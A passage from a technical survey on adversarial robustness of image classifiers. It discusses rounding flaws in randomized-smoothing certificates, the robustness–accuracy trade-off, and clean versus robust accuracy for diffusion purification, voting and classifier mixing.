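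### What could still invalidate a certificate

Gradient masking cannot inflate a certified radius, because certification uses neither gradients nor attacks. Certification counts the labels that f gives to random noisy copies of the image, and the theorem holds for every classifier with those vote shares. If f rounds its input or has a jagged loss surface, adversarial examples may be harder to find, but the radius depends only on the votes.

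The certificate applies only to the vote, so a system that classifies one noisy copy, or uses a different σ, doesn't have the guarantee. Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, or up to ten false certificates in 10,000 on average.

The base classifier must also classify each copy independently. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives the example of a program that answers 0 for its first million calls and 1 afterwards. Certification would finish before the answer changed, so the certificate would be worthless.

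Rounding in computer arithmetic is a subtler problem. The theorem assumes exact real numbers, whereas a computer rounds the sum of a pixel value and its noise. The rounding leaves traces of the original value, which a classifier can detect. For a single pixel value x, Voráček and Hein built a classifier that answers 1 if

(x − a) + a = x

holds exactly in the computer's arithmetic, and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic the two sides are always equal. With a = 210/255 and σ = 0.5, the computer found them equal for essentially every noisy copy of a, but for only 46% of the noisy copies of 0. Smoothing therefore certified a radius of 1.26 around a, even though the value 0, at a distance of only 0.82, gets the other label.

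They extended the trick to whole images and proved that a classifier could be certified at a radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images even though each had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company could use such a classifier to pass a safety test on known images.

*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) also attacks certified classifiers through rounding errors. As a remedy, it proposes interval arithmetic, which tracks a lower and an upper limit for each result. It demonstrates this remedy on linear models and exact certificates. Its attacks on smoothed classifiers do not show how many of the violations fall within the small failure probability that smoothing already allows.

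Voráček and Hein offer a corrected smoothing procedure for images, whose pixel values come from a fixed set of levels. It takes almost no extra time and assumes only a source of fair coin flips. On the ordinary classifiers they tested, the corrected certificates were very similar to the usual ones. They found no sign that rounding had inflated the usual certificates, but they still recommend the correction because a lack of counterexamples doesn't prove the usual procedure safe.

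## The trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy

Most defences that give real protection also cause the classifier to misclassify more unmodified images. This loss of accuracy may be unavoidable, because the data may not allow a classifier to be both robust and fully accurate. Or such a classifier may exist, and current defences lose accuracy because of how they work.

### A task in which robustness must cost accuracy

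Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task where the trade-off is unavoidable. Each example belongs to class +1 or −1 and has two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature equals the class label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise.
- Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with variance 1. Its mean is η for class +1 and −η for class −1.

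With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each one has the right sign only 51% of the time. But their average has a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 towards the other class. This moves the mean of the average from 0.03 to −0.03, while the strong feature keeps its sign.

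| Features used | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% |

Tsipras and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds however a classifier combines the features. In this task, any classifier with a clean error of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ, so one with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

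The proof depends on examples where the strong feature and the weak ones disagree. Without an attack, these are the 5% of examples where the strong feature is wrong, so an accurate classifier must usually follow the weak features. With 99% clean accuracy, it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these cases. After the attack, the features disagree in 95% of all examples, and now the strong feature is right. The weak features have exactly the distribution of the other class, so the classifier can't distinguish these examples from clean ones where the features disagree. It therefore still follows the strong feature in at most a fifth of them, or 19% of all examples.

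More training data would not remove this limit, because it comes from the distribution itself. The theorem shows that a trade-off can be unavoidable, but not that classifying photographs resembles this task. Tsipras and colleagues offer some evidence from linear classifiers on MNIST. Training only on the features that correlate well with the label produced a robust classifier without adversarial training. Adding less correlated features raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

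*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) reports that, across 18 ImageNet networks, attackers needed smaller changes to fool the more accurate ones. Its fitted curve for ℓ∞ distance falls from 0.046 at 60% accuracy to 0.016 at 80%. The networks also differed in design, so the pattern doesn't show that accuracy itself made them easier to fool.

### Are real image classes too close together?

If two images of different classes lie within 2ε of each other, an attacker can move both to the same point in between, and no classifier can label that point correctly for both. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real datasets contain such pairs. The table gives the smallest ℓ∞ distances they found between images of different classes. The figures for SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the ImageNet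 classes) leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images.

| Dataset | Twice the usual budget (2ε) | From test to training images | Between training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.812 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.220 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.110 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.224 | 0.180 |

Every distance is more than twice the budget. Yang and colleagues prove that a robust and perfectly accurate classifier exists whenever the classes are this far apart. This classifier measures the distance from the input to the nearest possible image of each class and picks the closest class. If an attacker moves a CIFAR-10 image by 0.031, it is within 0.031 of its own class and at least 0.212 − 0.031 = 0.181 from any other. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. Their theorem doesn't apply to the task that Tsipras and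 colleagues constructed, because its two classes follow normal distributions, which have no edges and therefore overlap.

However, a finite sample from that task would pass the same distance test. With 10,000 features of variance 1, even the closest pair among 50,000 examples would almost certainly differ by about 4 in some feature, far more than the 2ε of 0.12. Sampled images can therefore be far apart even when the trade-off is unavoidable. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements concern the images in the datasets and don't imply perfect accuracy on the whole distribution. The measurements do establish that some function labels all these benchmark images correctly and robustly.

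*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that a perfectly robust classifier can exist without being learnable from the available data, even when a simple algorithm learns perfect clean accuracy. Its "No Free Robustness" theorem describes a family of tasks for which this is the case.

The training results of Yang and colleagues suggest that learning is indeed the difficulty. On the training images, their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 99.84% clean accuracy and about 93% robust accuracy under ten steps of PGD. On test images, these figures fell to 83.51% and 43.51%. The network could therefore represent a function that was both accurate and robust on the 50,000 training images, but that function did not generalise to new images.

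Adding dropout during training narrowed the gap. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. On CIFAR-10, it raised the clean accuracy of standard adversarial training by 1.7 points and left robust accuracy almost unchanged. The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has higher clean and robust accuracy than the 2018 network of Mądry and colleagues, so the older trade-off was not a fixed limit.

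The remaining loss in clean accuracy depends on the threat model. Bunzel found that robust CIFAR-10 networks were on average 3.50 percentage points less accurate than matched ordinary networks at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. This was less than half the loss at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Only two of the 184 robust networks across all datasets were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, by about 0.4 points each.

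In the newest theoretical work, *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) study two-class problems with no limit on the classifier's complexity. They prove that, under certain conditions on the data, the decision boundary of the best robust classifier lies within a constant times √ε of the most accurate boundary, or within a constant times ε if that boundary is smooth. This supports the view that restricted classifiers are part of the problem. But a small distance can still mean a large loss of accuracy. In the constructed task, a shift of 0.06 reversed nearly every answer.

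Morris and colleagues extend the result to finite datasets with on the order of ε^(−Cd) examples, where d is the number of input values and C is between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10 images with ε = 8/255, this is more than 10^6,900 examples even when C = 1.5. The theorem therefore doesn't explain what a network can learn from 50,000 images.

### Why removing a perturbation also removes detail

Defences that alter the image lose accuracy for a more direct reason. Suppose a preprocessing step g removed every perturbation of up to 8/255 from every possible image, so that g(x + δ) = g(x) always held. Changing each value by at most 8/255 at a time can turn a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat in 32 steps, because 32 × 8 = 256. None of these steps would change the output of g, so it would return the same result for both pictures.

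A useful filter must let some small changes to an image through, and its accuracy depends on which ones. Ideally, its output would change only in the gaps between classes. Rounding and compression change the output at thresholds unrelated to the classes, and random noise hides both the attacker's faint changes and faint detail in the original image.

Stronger filters do more damage, as reducing bit depth illustrates. The table assumes that pixel values are evenly spread and that the attacker shifts them all by 8/255 in a chosen direction.

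| Bits per value | Levels | Largest error in a clean image | Values that the push moves to another level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 2/255 | 100% |
| 4 | 16 | 8.5/255 | 47% |
| 3 | 8 | 18/255 | 22% |
| 2 | 4 | 42.5/255 | 9% |
| 1 | 2 | 127.5/255 | 3% |

The average shift stays at about 8/255 in every row, as in the earlier example with eight levels. A classifier that adds up many pixel values therefore gains nothing from the coarser settings and gets a worse image. Lowering JPEG's quality setting also removes fine detail from clean images.

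### Accuracy at different noise levels

A diffusion purifier can do better than rounding because its network has learned which details are plausible. Lee and Kim measured how the amount of noise affects such a purifier on CIFAR-10, using 30 to 300 noising steps. The noise has a standard deviation of about 14/255 of the pixel range after 30 steps, about 43/255 after 100, about 92/255 after 200 and about 158/255 after 300.

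As the noise increased, clean accuracy fell continuously, while robust accuracy at 8/255 rose until about 200 steps and then fell. With the usual random sampler, robust accuracy was 44.77% at 100 steps and 50.43% at 200. The later fall is expected because robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

Purifying an image repeatedly also raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. On ImageNet at 4/255, one purification with 200 noising steps gave 64.80% clean accuracy and 19.84% robust accuracy. With a second purification, clean accuracy fell to 59.06% and robust accuracy rose to 25.00%.

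In randomised smoothing, the noise level σ also limits the radius the defence can certify. With 100,000 votes, the radius can't exceed 3.81σ, so a radius of 1 needs σ of at least 0.26 (about 67/255 per value) and a radius of 3 needs at least 0.79 (about 201/255). The defender has to choose σ before seeing the image, so a system built for large radii adds this noise to every image, including those nobody has attacked.

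### Clean accuracy before and after each defence

The next table compares the clean and robust accuracy of several defences. Each robust figure is for the strongest attack tried in the same set of tests as the clean figure, so a stronger attack may exist. The first five rows come from Du and colleagues, who averaged the classifier's output over 50 purifications. The next three come from Lee and Kim, whose attacks used approximate gradients. They took their classifier from RobustBench, which lists its accuracy as 94.78% on the full test set, so its accuracy on their 512 images may differ by about a point.

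The figures for the gradient penalty and adversarial training come from Yang and colleagues, who used only ten steps of PGD. Su and Balogh measured the clean accuracy of ATAC, their correction for CLIP, on 13 datasets and ran attacks on six of them.

| Defence | Images and budget | Clean, before | Clean, after | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 510 from CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 95.10% | 93.33% | 41.76% |
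| DiffPure | 510 from CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.10% | 94.62% | 77.65% |
| DiffPure | 100 from ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 90% | 77% | 22% |
| Diffusion in discrete steps | 510 from CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 95.10% | 90.79% | 35.48% |
| Smooth energy-based model | 510 from CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 95.10% | 84.51% | 6.08% |
| Eight-stage purifier | 512 from CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 94.78% | 90.16% | 55.82% |
| GDMP without guidance | 512 from CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 94.78% | 87.70% | 38.44% |
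| GDMP guided by SSIM | 512 from CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 94.78% | 93.75% | 6.88% |
| Gradient penalty | CIFAR-10 test set, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 93.81% | 80.74% | 21.32% |
| ATAC | 13 datasets, six attacked, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.57% | 60.20% | 7.21% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 test set, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 93.81% | 83.51% | 43.51% |

A small loss of clean accuracy is an advantage only if the defence also works, as the two GDMP rows show. Guidance towards the received image preserves both its content and its perturbation. Guidance with SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, therefore raises clean accuracy by six points but lowers robust accuracy by more than 31. An evaluator who used only BPDA would have missed this drop, because robust accuracy under BPDA was about 75% without guidance and 74% with SSIM.

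Other defences keep their clean accuracy for the same reason. Anti-adversary and the defences that falsify scores are designed never to change the label, so they lose no clean accuracy but also correct no adversarial examples. JPEG compression kept most of its clean accuracy in *Keep It Real*, but almost no accuracy remained under a long white-box attack. A filter that returned every image unchanged would also lose no clean accuracy, so high clean accuracy alone doesn't show that a defence works.

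The gradient penalty loses more clean accuracy than adversarial training and is only about half as robust. DiffPure performs best at the small ℓ2 budget, where it loses half a point. On ImageNet it loses 13 points, although the sample of 100 images gives a standard error of about four points.

### Voting and gradual noise

Part of the clean accuracy lost in purification is due to chance. Each run adds different noise and may lose different details, so a defender can recover some accuracy by combining several runs. A majority vote over 50 runs classifies an image correctly over 99% of the time if single runs are correct 70% of the time, but only about 6% of the time if single runs are correct 40% of the time.

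Combining several purification runs helps most on clean images, because the system usually classifies them correctly in a single run. For DiffPure, Du and colleagues found that averaging over 50 purifications raised clean accuracy from 88.82% to 93.33%, while robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 43.53% to 41.76%. At the smaller ℓ2 budget, where the system still classified most attacked images correctly in a single run, robust accuracy also rose, from 70.00% to 77.65%. Lee and Kim found that 40 runs added 8.17 points of clean accuracy at 200 noising steps without changing robust accuracy much, which makes the stronger noise setting more attractive.

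Classifying one image with fifty runs of DiffPure, at 100 steps each, takes 5,000 passes through the diffusion model. The defence also relies on keeping its random draws secret. *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which random purifiers lost most of their robust accuracy when the attacker knew the draws. The paper's own purifier uses fixed noise samples, which the attacker is assumed to know. It searches near the received image for one that a diffusion-type model can reconstruct well from noisy copies.

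Lee and Kim's purifier processes each image in eight stages, four with 30 noising steps, two with 50 and two with 125, and combines ten such runs. In their tests it matched DiffPure's clean accuracy of about 90% and raised robust accuracy from 46.84% to 55.82%. But it needs 4,700 passes per image, and its reported robust accuracy is probably too high, because attacks using exact gradients later lowered DiffPure's figure by several points.

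### Adjusting the strength to each image

A defender could also apply the full defence only to suspicious images. Suppose a detector sends 5% of clean images to a purifier that lowers accuracy by six points on the images it handles. If those images are typical, overall clean accuracy falls by about 0.3 points. But an attacked image that gets past the detector reaches the undefended classifier, so the attacker can target the detector as well as the purifier.

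Two of the defences for CLIP, TTC and ATAC, work this way. Both reduce clean accuracy modestly, but adaptive attacks removed most of their apparent robustness. One of the attacks on ATAC worked by preventing its correction from activating.

### Mixing an accurate classifier with a robust one

MixedNUTS, by Bai and colleagues, combines two classifiers. Among the 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks that Bunzel compared at 8/255, it came closest to the best ordinary classifier in clean accuracy, with a gap of 4.27 points. That implies about 95.2%, compared with 93.6% for the most robust network in the comparison.

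A weighted average shows how mixing can help. If aᵢ and rᵢ are the probabilities that the accurate and the robust classifier give to class i, the mixture's score is

mᵢ = (1 − α)aᵢ + αrᵢ

Suppose α is 0.6 and the robust classifier narrowly mislabels a clean picture of a dog, giving 0.4 to "dog" and 0.5 to "cat". If the accurate classifier gives 0.95 to "dog" and 0.02 to "cat", the mixture gives 0.62 to "dog" and about 0.31 to "cat", which corrects the mistake.

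Suppose an attacker makes the accurate classifier give all its probability to "cat". The mixture still picks "dog" if the robust classifier gives "dog" 0.9 and "cat" 0.05, because the mixture's scores are then 0.54 and 0.43. It fails if the robust classifier gives them 0.6 and 0.3. In general, the robust classifier's probability for the correct class must exceed its probability for the attacker's class by more than (1 − α)/α, which is 0.67 here. With α at 0.5 or below, an attacker who fully controls the accurate classifier can always fool the mixture. Mixing therefore works best when the robust classifier is very confident when it is right under attack and unsure when it is wrong on clean images.

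Mixing lets the owner of an accurate classifier keep it unchanged, but requires running a second network for every image. It also doesn't avoid adversarial training, because the robust network in MixedNUTS is adversarially trained. Placing a purifier in front of such a network is a poor substitute. When Lee and Kim did this with a strong adversarially trained classifier, its robust accuracy fell from 69.03% to 58.24% with 100 noising steps and to 52.97% with 200.
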